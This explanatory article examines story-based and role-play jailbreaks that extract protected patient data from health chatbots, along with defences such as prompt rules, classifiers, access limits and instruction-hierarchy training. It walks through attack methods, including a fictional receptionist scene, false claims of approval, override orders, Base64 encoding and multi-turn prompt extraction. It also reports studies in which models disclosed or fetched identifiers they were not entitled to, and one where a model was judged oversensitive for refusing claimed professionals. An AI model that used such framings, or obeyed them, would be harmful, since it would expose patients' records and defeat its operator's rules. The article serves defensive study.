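# Defences against story-based prompts that extract protected data from health chatbots, and where they fail

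## What a health chatbot holds and who might see it

A health chatbot is a program that answers questions about symptoms, appointments or medical records in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Hospitals put chatbots on their patient portals to book visits and sort callers by urgency, and technology companies offer them directly to the public. Harvard Law Today reported in 2026 that about a quarter of Americans say they use a chatbot for medical advice.

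Some of these chatbots hold data that they must not give to every user, such as another patient's record, the operator's hidden instructions, or clinical notes from the model's training. The chatbot may refuse a direct request for this data, but a user can also place the request inside a story, a role-play or an invented clinical situation, so that answering seems like part of the scene. This technique, called context embedding, is a form of jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer or operator has forbidden.

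Operators have four main kinds of defence. They can write privacy rules into the chatbot's instructions and choose a model trained to put those instructions above the user's. They can run an input classifier, which checks the user's message before the chatbot answers, or an output filter, which checks, edits or blocks the answer before the user sees it. They can also keep the data out of the model's reach. Which of these defences has any effect depends on where the data is held.

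### How the context comes together

An LLM by itself retains nothing between replies. Each time a user sends a message, the chatbot's software assembles a block of text, called the context, and passes all of it to the model. The context usually starts with the system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions, followed by the earlier turns of the conversation. Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which the software searches a collection of documents or records for passages relevant to the message and adds them to the context. If the model then writes a request to a tool, such as a query to a booking database, the software runs the query, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

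Markers separate these parts, but the model processes the markers and everything else as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each possible next token is. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. In an old attack, text typed into a web form ran as a command on the database behind it. Programmers stopped this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance what is command and what is data, so that input cannot run as a command. An LLM has no such mechanism. Developers can label the data sections or train the model to favour the operator's instructions, which reduces the risk but does not create a boundary that the model cannot cross. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully close this gap, though he has not proved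 it.

He is mostly concerned with instructions hidden in data, but the same design also matters for disclosure. A test result and the rule against revealing it reach the model in the same form, and the rule can only make the result less likely to appear in the answer.

Suppose a small clinic runs an appointment assistant on its website. To let the assistant move bookings, the clinic's software loads the day's appointment list into the assistant's context. One entry lists the reason for a visit by Helen Brandt, an invented patient, as discussing a positive hepatitis C test. The system prompt includes an instruction not to discuss other patients. A different user, logged in to change his own booking, asks for a short story in which a receptionist reads aloud from Helen Brandt's chart. The assistant could decline, or write the story with made-up contents. It fails if the story contains the real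 test result, which is already in its context.

### Five places where protected data can sit

The model receives the same system prompt in every conversation. The operator's developers can read it, and in many set-ups so can the company that hosts the model. Users normally cannot, unless one of them gets the model to repeat it. Because the text is the same for everyone, access checks cannot restrict it by user, and the operator has to rely on rules, classifiers and filters. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, advise keeping passwords, access keys and confidential patient data out of system prompts. Leaving out patient data does little to reduce the chatbot's usefulness, because a fact about one patient has no use in most other people's conversations.

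Retrieved records change from message to message. The operator can still check who is asking before retrieving a record, and can keep out of the context any record that the logged-in user has no right to see. Once a record is in the context, the model has its full text, and the operator again depends on rules, classifiers and filters. The clinic's appointment list is one of these retrieved records, and the clinic could have fetched the times without the reasons for visit. The Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen explained to Harvard Law Today that doctors habitually limit what they share in this way. A doctor who refers a patient with a new breast mass to a surgeon, in his example, sends the imaging, the pathology and the pertinent history, but leaves out a psychiatric record from ten years earlier.

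Conversation memory covers the current exchange and, in some products, notes saved from earlier ones. Most of it came from the user, so repeating it to the same user usually harms nobody. It can expose one person's information to another when the software loads the wrong person's memory or when two people share an account. Goh and colleagues recommend separate session memory for each authenticated user. An input classifier would be a poor substitute, because a question about what the user told the chatbot last week is ordinary.

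Staff can often see these conversations as well. *SoK*, a survey of privacy risks in healthcare LLMs (Tahera, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026), describes engineers who see whole dialogues while debugging. The text appears in runtime logs and can be recovered from the key-value cache, which is held in the processor's memory so that the model doesn't have to recompute earlier turns. Encryption protects a message on its way to the server, but the server handles it as plain text. Classifiers and output filters don't prevent this access, because engineers can read the text without querying the chatbot.

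A record behind a tool stays in the clinic's database until the model requests it. Who can read it depends on the login the tool uses. If the clinic gave the assistant a single account that opens every chart, any user who can steer the assistant can in effect use that account. David C recommends planning for this worst case. Classifiers and filters can act before and after the query, and tool access controls can block the query.

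The last place is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning a model (training it further) on clinical notes may leave recoverable pieces of those notes in the weights, which is called memorisation. *Considerations for Patient Privacy of Large Language Models in Health Care* (2025), a review of 464 studies that used patient data with LLMs, cites evidence that fine-tuning can significantly increase memorisation. In 178 of those studies, the researchers did not report whether they had taken effective measures to protect the data. Weights carry no permissions for individual patients, and everyone who can message the model uses the same weights, so an access check cannot control which of these users see memorised text. The developer can clean the notes before training, and the operator can filter the answers.

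### An attacker who can only type

The attacker, who could be Helen Brandt's neighbour, can only send messages to the chatbot and read its replies. They may have an ordinary patient account, know the target's name and reword the request after each refusal over many turns. They cannot read the server's logs, alter a document in the clinic's files or change the model.

Much of the security literature deals with a different attacker, one who never talks to the chatbot. David C describes a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's LLM to approve it. In a hospital, according to Goh and colleagues, the hidden instruction could be in an imported clinical note. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not authorise. A user can type it, or a document can contain it, as in these examples, which is called indirect prompt injection. In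 an indirect attack, the user may be the victim, and a classifier that checks only the user's message will miss the injected text.

Goh and colleagues also separate direct prompt injection, where the user orders the model to disregard its instructions and list patients with some diagnosis, from jailbreaks that work through role-play or hypothetical framing. A story that draws out Helen Brandt's result has features of both, because it gets the assistant to break its operator's rule but need not contain anything that looks like an order to do so. Goh and colleagues' example of fictional framing is a request for unsafe medical advice rather than for a protected record. Their article is a viewpoint that proposes layered defences but does not test them.

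Ordinary breaches form another group. Tahera and colleagues list ransomware gangs, such as those behind the WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service, along with misconfigured servers and staff who export records through informal channels. This data does not leak through a chatbot's answers, and the remedy is general computer security. One of their categories does overlap with the attacker who types prompts. Someone with query access can probe a model's outputs to work out whether its developers adapted it using data from a small group of patients, such as people with a rare cancer. This attacker draws a statistical inference from many answers rather than seeking one sentence from one chart, as the clinic's user does.

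### What the law protects

The main US statute is HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act. It covers protected health information (PHI), which is health information linked to an identifiable person, when it is held or transmitted by regulated organisations. These include health plans, most healthcare providers and the clearinghouses that process their transactions. HIPAA also applies to "business associates", the companies that handle PHI for these organisations. Mondaq's *HIPAA In The Age Of AI* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) updated its guidance in July 2026 to name a third-party AI chatbot on a provider's patient portal as a clear example of a business associate. If the clinic bought its assistant from a vendor that handles patient data for it, HIPAA binds both the clinic and the vendor.

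Both must also follow the "minimum necessary" standard. The regulation, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, requires reasonable efforts to limit the PHI they use, disclose or request to the minimum needed for the purpose. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* lists the exemptions, which include disclosures to a healthcare provider for treatment, a provider's requests for that purpose, disclosures to the patient concerned, and disclosures that the patient has authorised or another law requires.

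HHS's *Won't HIPAA's minimum necessary restrictions impede the delivery of quality health care* explains that the treatment exemption covers disclosures between providers but not a provider's internal uses of PHI for treatment. A clinic may still adopt role-based policies that give staff who treat a patient access to the entire record. Such a policy is harder to apply to an appointment assistant, because rescheduling a booking does not require a patient's hepatitis result.

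An invented clinical situation can also exploit the exemption. A user who claims to be Helen Brandt's doctor is claiming to belong to the exempt group, and the chatbot has no evidence beyond the typed claim. HHS lets an organisation rely on the judgement of certain requesters, including other regulated providers, about how much information they need, but the reliance must be reasonable in the circumstances.

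HHS amended the HIPAA Privacy Rule on November 19, 2026, but left the standard largely unchanged. It declined to adopt a further exemption it had proposed for care coordination and case management, according to National Law Review's *HIPAA Privacy Final Rule Changes*. National Law Review's *OCR Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* reports that public comments had persuaded the department that the exemption would erode patients' confidence in the privacy of their records. The amended rule takes effect on January 19, 2027, and regulated organisations have until July 19 to comply.

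Many consumer chatbots fall outside these protections. As Cohen pointed out to Harvard Law Today, a patient who uploads a chart to one is moving information out of the regulated system to a company that HIPAA does not cover. Protection then depends largely on the company's terms of service, which the company can change. The 2026 rule makes a similar distinction. DLA Piper's *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes To Right Of Access* (2026) reports that the rule defines a "personal health application" as one that an individual uses to access their own health information, and that HHS states such applications are by definition not subject to HIPAA. Under the interpretation in Mayer Brown's *HHS Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* (2026), portals that a regulated organisation runs will generally not qualify, while some apps sold directly to consumers may.

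The same model can therefore fall on either side of the line, depending on the product. Holland & Hart's *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* says that the big vendors' consumer products typically don't come with the contract HIPAA requires of a business associate, but some of their enterprise products do offer it. A doctor who switches from a work computer to a personal phone can cross the line without noticing.

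Other American laws fill part of the gap. According to PYMNTS's *Digital Health Providers Face Overlapping Federal and State Rules* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission's Health Breach Notification Rule can apply to certain consumer health apps, and Washington State's My Health My Data Act gives consumers a right to have their health data deleted. California will go further from January 1, 2027, when a business that offers a consumer health chatbot will count as a healthcare provider under the state's medical confidentiality law, according to Hunton's *California Law Extends CMIA Protections to Health Care Chatbots*.

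The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects any information about an identifiable person, whatever type of organisation holds it. It therefore covers a company that offers a consumer chatbot to people in the EU, even if the company is not a healthcare provider. The GDPR treats health data as a special category that organisations may process only on listed grounds, such as explicit consent or the provision of care. Its principle of data minimisation resembles the US "minimum necessary" rule but has no general exemption for treatment.

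### Measuring attacks and mistakes

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden result under a stated rule for what counts. The rate depends heavily on this rule. In the clinic's case, a strict rule might count only stories that name hepatitis C, while a looser one would also count a story in which the receptionist hints at it by mentioning a liver specialist. To rule out lucky guesses, testers can plant a canary in the record, a unique invented string that could not appear in an answer by chance.

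The number of turns an attacker gets also matters. Goh and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Agarwal and co-workers tried to extract hidden prompts from ten models. Their multi-turn attack, which exploited the models' tendency to go along with the user, raised the average success rate from 17.7% to 86.2%. The models are old and the attack did not use a story, so these figures don't indicate what the clinic should expect today, but they show how far a single-message success rate can understate what a persistent attacker achieves. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 2% per attempt, fifty attempts give about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, since a defence that stops one wording will often stop similar ones, but an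 attacker who learns from each refusal can also do better than the formula suggests.

A defence makes the opposite mistake, a false positive, when it blocks a legitimate message or answer. Legitimate users include Helen Brandt, asking about her own result, and a nurse who wants a role-play with a made-up patient to train new receptionists. Because attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can mean that most blocked messages are legitimate. Suppose the assistant receives 2,000 messages a day, four of them attacks, and a classifier blocks three of the attacks and 1% of the legitimate messages. It then blocks about 23 messages a day, about 20 of them legitimate.

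## Why a story can change what a chatbot discloses

In context embedding, the user puts a request for protected data inside a story or other invented situation. The assistant's rule against discussing other patients plainly applies when the man on the clinic's website asks what Helen Brandt is coming in for. If he instead asks for a scene at the reception desk, he has set a writing task, and her test result would make the scene more complete.

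Context embedding can also use a false claim instead of a story. A user who pretends to be covering for Helen Brandt's doctor, for example, invents circumstances in which an answer would be proper. A bare order to ignore the rules doesn't count, because it invents no such circumstances. Attackers often combine such an order with context embedding, which makes it hard to tell which one worked.

### Overlapping names

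The term has no settled meaning. In machine learning, "embedding" usually has an unrelated meaning, a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. Security researchers have several other names for all or part of the technique, and they define these names differently.

In role-play, the user gives the model a character or a profession. *CARES* (2025), a safety benchmark for medical LLMs, includes a role-play method that embeds a harmful request in a plausible context, which is close to the definition used here. But its instructions forbid added narrative, so its prompts have a character but hardly any story. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a classification of jailbreaks meant to help detect them, distinguishes role-play from fictional framing (jokes, stories and imagined scenarios) and from "benign context framing", where the surrounding scenario makes a request look less risky. The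 scene at the clinic's reception desk would fit all three categories. *PIAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of prompt injection techniques, groups personas, stories, hypotheticals and games under scenario framing.

Scenario nesting places one fictional scene inside another. One example is DeepInception, an attack method that *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) describes as a fixed template of nested fiction. Scenario nesting overlaps with role-play, so two papers that report success rates for "role-play" may have tested quite different prompts. An experiment is more informative if it keeps the request fixed and changes only the framing. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) does this in part of its test set for jailbreak detectors, with many scenarios written for the same goal.

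The closest term for this disclosure problem is context hijacking, which *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) uses for an attack that changes the apparent circumstances of a conversation so that sharing private data seems appropriate. In the paper, the attacker is an outside party, such as a restaurant, that messages someone's personal AI assistant and tries to get more of that person's data than a booking requires. At the clinic, the attacker is the chatbot's own user and the data belongs to another patient, but the method is the same.

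### Who receives the information

Bagdasarian and colleagues define what counts as private using contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information, judged by the norms of the setting. Each flow has five parts: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the transmission principle (the terms under which the information passes, such as that the recipient will keep it confidential). Changing any of these can turn an acceptable flow into a breach. For example, a laboratory may send Helen Brandt's hepatitis result to her doctor for treatment, but the clinic may not send it to her neighbour.

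Suppose the neighbour asks for a story in which the receptionist reads the chart to the doctor who is about to see her.

| Element | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The receptionist | The clinic's assistant |
| Recipient | The treating doctor | The neighbour |
| Subject | Helen Brandt | Helen Brandt |
| Type of information | Her hepatitis C result | Her hepatitis C result, if the assistant uses the real one |
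| Transmission principle | Staff share what the doctor needs for treatment | None that permits the disclosure |

Within the story, the disclosure is acceptable because receptionists pass charts to doctors every day. But everything the receptionist says also appears on the neighbour's screen. To refuse correctly, the assistant has to apply the clinic's rule to the neighbour, even though most of the text it is given describes the doctor as the recipient.

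A false claim about one element can be enough to make a chatbot retrieve protected data. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) gave five models clinical tasks that did not require patients' identities, and a tool that returned names, addresses and other identifiers. They used no stories, but in one set of messages the user claimed, without evidence, that all tool use had been approved. This changes only the transmission principle. Under instructions ranging from no privacy rule to a strict policy, three of the models called the tool in 43% to 76% of trials with this claim, compared with 0.3% to 1.3% when the user made a direct request. Claude Opus 4.8 never called it on these tasks, and GPT-5.5 almost never did under the same instructions, though the researchers ran each of those two only once.

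Bagdasarian and colleagues argue that contextual privacy is harder to defend than an absolute secret. The assistant can refuse to reveal an access key in the clinic's system prompt whatever the story, because no patient should see it. But it sometimes has to disclose Helen Brandt's reason for visiting, because she may ask about it herself or her doctor may need it. An attacker can work out which circumstances would permit the disclosure and pretend they apply.

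The AirGapAgent study tested whether an invented situation can make an agent disclose protected data, using made-up user profiles with 26 fields, including medications and mental health. An agent built on Google's Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the data it should have withheld when the outside party asked for it directly, and 45% after a single hijacking message. In one example, a restaurant's message claims that aliens have invaded and will attack the Earth unless the agent reveals its user's age. One response accepted the emergency as a reason to share, while another called the message a likely scam. The message also told the agent to ignore privacy norms, so the invented situation may not be the only cause of the disclosures. The study includes a defence, AirGapAgent, which withholds data that the task does not need, but the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

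### Why safety training fails to stop it

Developers train a model first to predict text, then to follow instructions, and also to refuse certain requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two ways that refusal training can fail. In the first, which they call competing objectives, an attacker exploits the fact that training also rewards the model for being helpful and for continuing text plausibly, and writes a prompt that sets these aims against refusal. A request for a short story looks harmless, and training discourages the model from refusing harmless requests. If a receptionist in the story has opened a patient's chart, the most likely continuation is what she reads, and a refusal in the middle of the scene would be unusual.

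The direct evidence for this account comes from prompts simpler than stories. Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 32 harmful requests. It answered 3% when asked directly, 22% when the prompt also told it to begin with an enthusiastic agreement, and 6% when the required opening was "Hello!" instead. Rules against the usual wording of a refusal raised the rate to 25%, and reversing those rules reduced it to zero. The sample is small (22% is seven requests), but the comparisons suggest that the particular instructions mattered, not just the extra text.

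*When helpfulness backfires* examines a similar conflict, in which putting too much weight on helpfulness can lead models to comply with requests for false medical information. Disclosing a record is quite different, but the pressure to comply may be the same.

Wei and colleagues call the second failure mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from a much wider range of text than its refusal training covers, so it may understand a request in a form that none of its refusal examples used. Their clearest case is Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and numbers. GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful requests when the researchers encoded both the request and the answer this way. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding, so GPT-4's greater ability made it easier to attack.

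The same account may apply to stories, even though they are in plain language. Models learn from a great deal of fiction, including scenes in hospitals, but their refusal training may contain few scenes in which a character's ordinary dialogue would expose a real patient. Tests of role-play prompts offer some support for this. One role-play prompt that circulated online got GPT-4 to answer 75% of 32 harmful requests, while Claude v1.3 refused all of them under every role-play attack. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. Yet that training did not protect Claude against other kinds of attack, at least one of which succeeded for each of the 32 requests.

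That protection also led Claude to refuse a harmless control request when it came inside one of the role-play prompts. An assistant that did the same would turn away the nurse who wants to train receptionists with a made-up patient.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the refusal examples are too narrow, developers can add stories and invented clinical situations, although attackers will look for forms that the new examples don't cover. If helpfulness is outweighing refusal, Wei and colleagues argue, more data and larger models won't solve the problem, because training rewards conflicting goals. A successful story often fits both explanations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tries to test whether safety training is too narrow by combining attacks that a model resists individually, on the theory that the combination falls outside that training.

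Neither account is established. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the inner workings of the commercial models, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two accounts as a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for these failures are poorly understood.

### Harmful advice

A successful attack on a health chatbot can produce harmful advice, invented details about a patient, or real protected data. Only the last is a disclosure, but published attack success rates often combine these outcomes or count only harmful advice.

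In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, injected text led chatbots to make unsafe recommendations in 102 of 108 simulated dialogues, including for drugs that are dangerous in pregnancy. A patient who follows such advice could be harmed even if the chatbot holds no protected data. In multi-turn medical tests such as *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), the attacker also seeks harmful medical information rather than a patient's record.

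The most relevant study of role-play in medicine has the same limit. In *Ethical Risks in Deploying Large Language Models*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested seven models against Chinese standards of medical ethics from August to November 2025. The tests covered eight themes, including organ trafficking, commercial surrogacy, medical bribery and concealing a positive HIV test. Each theme had three scenarios, which gave 168 samples across the seven models. In each scenario, the user took on a fictional professional identity, such as a police officer investigating the organ trade, and approached the forbidden question over at least two turns.

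When the researchers asked about each theme directly for comparison, the success rate was close to zero. GPT-4.1 tended to simply refuse, while the other models usually explained the ethical and legal problems and advised against the plan.

The researchers scored responses on a seven-level scale. A refusal or an irrelevant answer scored 0, and ethical answers could score higher. Harmful answers ranged from −1, for general information with a risk warning, to −4, for detailed, usable instructions with no warning. Any score below zero counted as a success for the attacker. By this rule, 138 of the 168 attacks (82.1%) succeeded. A stricter rule that counted only detailed, usable guidance would give 72.6%. The rates for individual models imply about 143 successes rather than 138, so the total is best read as approximate. The researchers do not state who did the scoring.

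Claude Sonnet 4, in its reasoning mode, gave harmful answers in 38% of samples and GPT-5 in 63%, while the other five models did so in 96% to 100%. Claude often questioned the user's claimed profession and suggested official or published sources instead. Huang and colleagues consider Claude oversensitive because it would treat a genuine professional the same way, and they recommend checking the identity of users who ask for sensitive information. In terms of contextual integrity, this check would replace the claimed recipient with a verified one.

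The comparison with direct questions cannot isolate the effect of the story, because the attacks added a role, a scenario and extra turns together. Any of these could account for part of the rise of about 80 percentage points. The choice of standard also matters, since commercial surrogacy is legal in some of the countries whose texts the international models were trained on.

Above all, the study measured harmful content, not data leakage. It covered role-play and medical topics, but included no protected health data and tested no defence beyond the models' own training. Even the HIV theme was about hiding a test result, and the models had no real patient's result to reveal. The 82.1% is therefore not an estimate of how often a story would extract Helen Brandt's record from the clinic's assistant.

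Wei and colleagues wrote two requests for personal information that a model might have memorised in training. GPT-4 answered at least one of them when asked directly, but it gave no personal information in response to a role-play prompt that had worked on 75% of harmful requests to the same model. Two requests are far too few to show that role-play is harmless to privacy.

### Invented and real records

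If the receptionist in the story reads out a positive hepatitis C test, the sentence alone does not show whether the assistant copied the result from the appointment list or made it up as a plausible diagnosis for a story about a clinic.

Researchers score invented data in opposite ways. Wei and colleagues count any response that addresses the forbidden request, without checking its accuracy, so a made-up chart could count as a successful attack. Under the rule in *AirGapAgent*, an agent that invents the requested data has protected the real data. An invented diagnosis can still hurt Helen Brandt if her neighbour believes it and repeats it. Keeping her record away from the assistant would prevent disclosure but not this harm.

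To distinguish the two, a tester needs a known secret to compare with the answer. Lee and colleagues replaced the identifiers in 100 synthetic patient records with known strings, called canaries, and then searched the models' answers for them. The canaries could reach an answer only through the identifier tool, so a match meant that the model had disclosed data from the record. But a search for exact strings misses paraphrases, and the canaries stood in for names, numbers and addresses, not diagnoses. If a clinic planted an invented specimen number beside a test result, a story that named the disease but not the number would still pass the check.

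*Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025) offers a way to detect hints. An adversary model talks to the agent that holds a patient's data, then chooses the patient's mental condition from a list. An evaluator that knows the true condition also checks whether the conversation leaked it. This could detect a story that mentions a liver specialist without naming hepatitis. The adversary's accuracy needs a correction for guessing, because with four conditions to choose from, an adversary that learned nothing would still be right about a quarter of the time.

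To tell whether a story changes what a chatbot discloses, testers also need to know how it responds to a direct request. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* reports high failure rates for every model on 81 privacy scenarios, even when the user asked directly. If a direct request already works, a high success rate for story-based prompts is little evidence that the story made a difference.

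Even a correct check of the final answer can miss protected data that the model fetched before writing it. In Lee and colleagues' tests under the strictest policy, three models still fetched identifiers, and in roughly 48% to 93% of the cases where they did, they left every canary out of the final answer. The clinic's assistant could likewise open Helen Brandt's chart and then write a scene with invented contents. The neighbour would learn nothing about her from that answer, but her record would be in the assistant's context, and his next message might extract it.

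## Privacy rules in the prompt and training models to rank instructions

The easiest defence to change is a sentence in the system prompt. The clinic's assistant already has an instruction not to discuss other patients, and the clinic can reword it in a minute without retraining the model or changing any software.

Such a rule works differently from an access control. A database permission depends on who is asking and which record they want, regardless of how they word the request. The model's answer does depend on the wording, so the rule can only make a disclosure less likely. If *r* is the rule, *d* the appointment list and *q* the user's latest message, the probability that the answer reveals Helen Brandt's result is P(leak | *r*, *d*, *q*). The rule may bring this probability close to zero when *q* is a direct question, but the probability may be higher for a different *q*, and the user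 chooses *q*. A test of a written rule therefore shows only how well it works for the requests that the testers tried.

### What a written rule changes

A general privacy rule made only a modest difference in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, a study of 15 models from 2024 and 2025. The study used dynamic red-teaming, in which automated attackers probe a model for failures and rework their requests when an attempt fails. Its 81 privacy scenarios cover eight kinds of violation, including emails to the wrong recipient, posts on social media and messages that share more than a task requires. In each, a user asks for something that would breach HIPAA or the GDPR if the model supplied it.

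With no privacy instruction, the models failed in 86.46% of scenarios on average. The researchers added a line to the system prompt telling the model to fulfil the user's request while strictly following privacy rules, including HIPAA and the GDPR. The average failure rate fell to 66.75%, so the line prevented a little under a quarter of the failures.

The wording of the privacy line may partly explain the failures. Under it, the model has to both fulfil the request and obey laws that forbid it, with no explanation of what those laws require in the situation. The researchers also asked for text ready to copy, with no commentary, which could have suppressed warnings. But when they dropped that requirement from the version without a privacy line, the failure rate fell only to 84.00%.

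The users in these scenarios ask for help with an improper disclosure rather than trying to extract a secret from the model. The study covers health data and a written rule, but it measures whether a model recognises a breach. The clinic's assistant would also have to withhold a record in its own context from the person it is talking to.

The researchers then disguised the requests for the ten models whose failure rate with the privacy line was below 80%. Average success rates were 27.0% for vaguer wording, 30.9% for a kind motive, and 44.8% for unrelated instructions that distracted from the privacy issue. The most effective disguise, at 49.1%, was a reminder to keep the information confidential, attached to a request that passed patient data to a third party. After all the disguises, Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest failure rate, 72.84%, and two models failed in every scenario. GPT-4o judged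 the answers, and its judgements matched those of physicians on 186 of the 200 answers they checked.

None of these disguises is a story, but the kind motive and the confidentiality reminder, like context embedding, change the apparent circumstances of a request. The reminder's success is a problem for operators who rely on general privacy wording, because a user can use similar wording to make an improper request look careful.

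A privacy rule can also fail when nobody is attacking. In *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation*, Chim, Pearson and colleagues (2026) studied ambient scribes, which turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a clinical note. They added private details about a third person, such as a cousin's mental health, to transcripts of simulated consultations. The details were irrelevant to the patient's care, so a good note would omit them. They combined ten patients, six relationships to the third person and seven topics to make 420 transcripts, then had six models available in late 2024 write notes from them.

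The privacy rule required the model to include only information relevant to the patient's care. In a second experiment, the model wrote a note without the rule and then edited it. The editing instruction was either a general request to preserve privacy or the same relevance rule. The table gives the share of notes, written under standard clinical headings, that contained any of the third person's details.

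| Model | No rule | Rule while writing | Vague editing instruction | Specific editing instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 13% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 9% | 20% | 6% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 28% | 21% | 19% | 2% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 24% | 18% | 22% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14% | 7% | 12% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% | 7% | 18% | 3% |

The rule reduced leakage in all six models but did not eliminate it in any of them. The difference between the last two columns suggests that a rule should state what to leave out, because a general request for privacy had little effect. The specific edit also removed useful material. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes contained 79% of the facts in the reference notes when it followed the rule while writing, and 69% after the specific edit. The leakage rates are approximate because they come from an automatic search, which had 86% precision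 and 84% recall according to one annotator's check.

When Chim and colleagues asked the models whether a clinician may share such details through the patient's record, the models correctly answered no 83% to 100% of the time, so failure to recognise the norm does not explain most of these leaks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every question right and still leaked details in 7% of its notes under the rule. A few notes from other models disclosed a named person's health problems by stating that these were irrelevant and had been left out. Chim and colleagues suspect that the models could not reconcile the demand for a complete note with the demand to omit things. The neighbour's request for a realistic scene would create a similar conflict for the clinic's assistant, although this study included no stories or attacker.

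### Chatbots that must hide a diagnosis

Medical schools and researchers use chatbots that play patients. The prompt describes the case and includes an instruction not to reveal the diagnosis, because the person interviewing the chatbot is supposed to work that out.

Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI to Train Future Clinicians in Depression Assessment*, built three such patients with GPT-4 for medical students. They instructed the chatbot to reveal details only when asked, and added safeguards against attempts to make it repeat its hidden prompt, which contained the full description of the character. Experts examined 778 answers from 23 conversations and judged that the chatbot stayed in role in 725 (93.2%). The users were students practising an interview, so this figure reflects ordinary use. An answer could also count as out of role for contradicting the script, which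 is a different fault from exposing it.

Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, tested a simulated patient with deliberate attacks. The paper is mainly about an AI agent that acts as the doctor in an emergency department. The agent interviews the simulated patient, a second chatbot that answers from the documented history of a real, de-identified patient. This chatbot was instructed to disregard information the patient could not yet have, such as the final diagnosis or findings from emergency department scans.

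The researchers wrote 11 adversarial prompts in which the user asked for exhaustive clinical reasoning, told the chatbot to ignore its instructions, impersonated a supervisor, or requested a role-play or a poem. They sent each prompt separately to the chatbot in 80 cases, and one physician reviewed the 880 replies. None revealed a diagnosis or other conclusion that the patient should not have known.

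Few studies combine fictional framing, clinical data and a written rule, as this test does. Its result is much better than those for general privacy rules, but several features of the design make it less reassuring for clinics. The researchers had replaced mentions of the diagnosis in the patients' reports with blanks while preparing the data. Other diagnostic information may have remained, but it is uncertain how many of the 80 prompts contained a secret that the chatbot could have revealed.

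The result also depends on what counts as a leak. In 119 replies (13.5%), the chatbot mentioned earlier tests or a referring doctor's suspicions. The researchers counted these details as things a real patient would know, which is reasonable for their purpose. Most of these replies came from pancreatic cancer cases, where patients often arrive after scans or a biopsy elsewhere.

The 880 replies also came from only 80 cases, with 11 replies each. Counting by case, zero leaks means that up to about 4% of similar cases could still leak to at least one of the prompts (3 divided by 80, a standard approximation for a 95% limit). If all 880 replies were independent, the limit would be about 0.3% of replies. The prompts were also fixed, whereas a persistent user would react to each refusal.

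The role itself may have helped. A simulated patient who revealed the diagnosis would be out of character, because someone who has just arrived at an emergency department does not know it. At the clinic, disclosure would fit the role, because a receptionist with an open chart would know the result.

### How training ranks instructions

Developers try to teach a model how to decide between an operator's rule and a conflicting user request by training it on an instruction hierarchy. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now several generations old. The hierarchy ranks the system message first, the user's messages second, and text returned by tools last.

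The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that is aligned with the higher-ranked ones, such as a customer's request that a car-sales chatbot speak Spanish. An instruction is misaligned if it conflicts with the operator's instructions or is unrelated to the chatbot's task. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction and carry on or, if that is impossible, refuse.

To produce aligned examples, the researchers had a language model write compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into parts, which the researchers placed at different levels of the hierarchy. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the answer it would have given if the whole request had been in the system message. These examples teach the model to keep following users' legitimate instructions.

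To create misaligned examples, the researchers had a language model write system messages containing rules, such as never to give legal advice, and then user messages designed to trick a chatbot into breaking them. They usually taught the model being trained to respond as it would have without the trick. When no such response was possible, they trained it to refuse. An example of this type for the clinic would pair the rule about other patients with a message telling the assistant to forget the rule and print Helen Brandt's entry.

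They treated questions about the system message separately. The chatbot should refuse requests to repeat the message or reveal an access key inside it, but it should answer simple questions about what it can do, such as whether it can browse the web.

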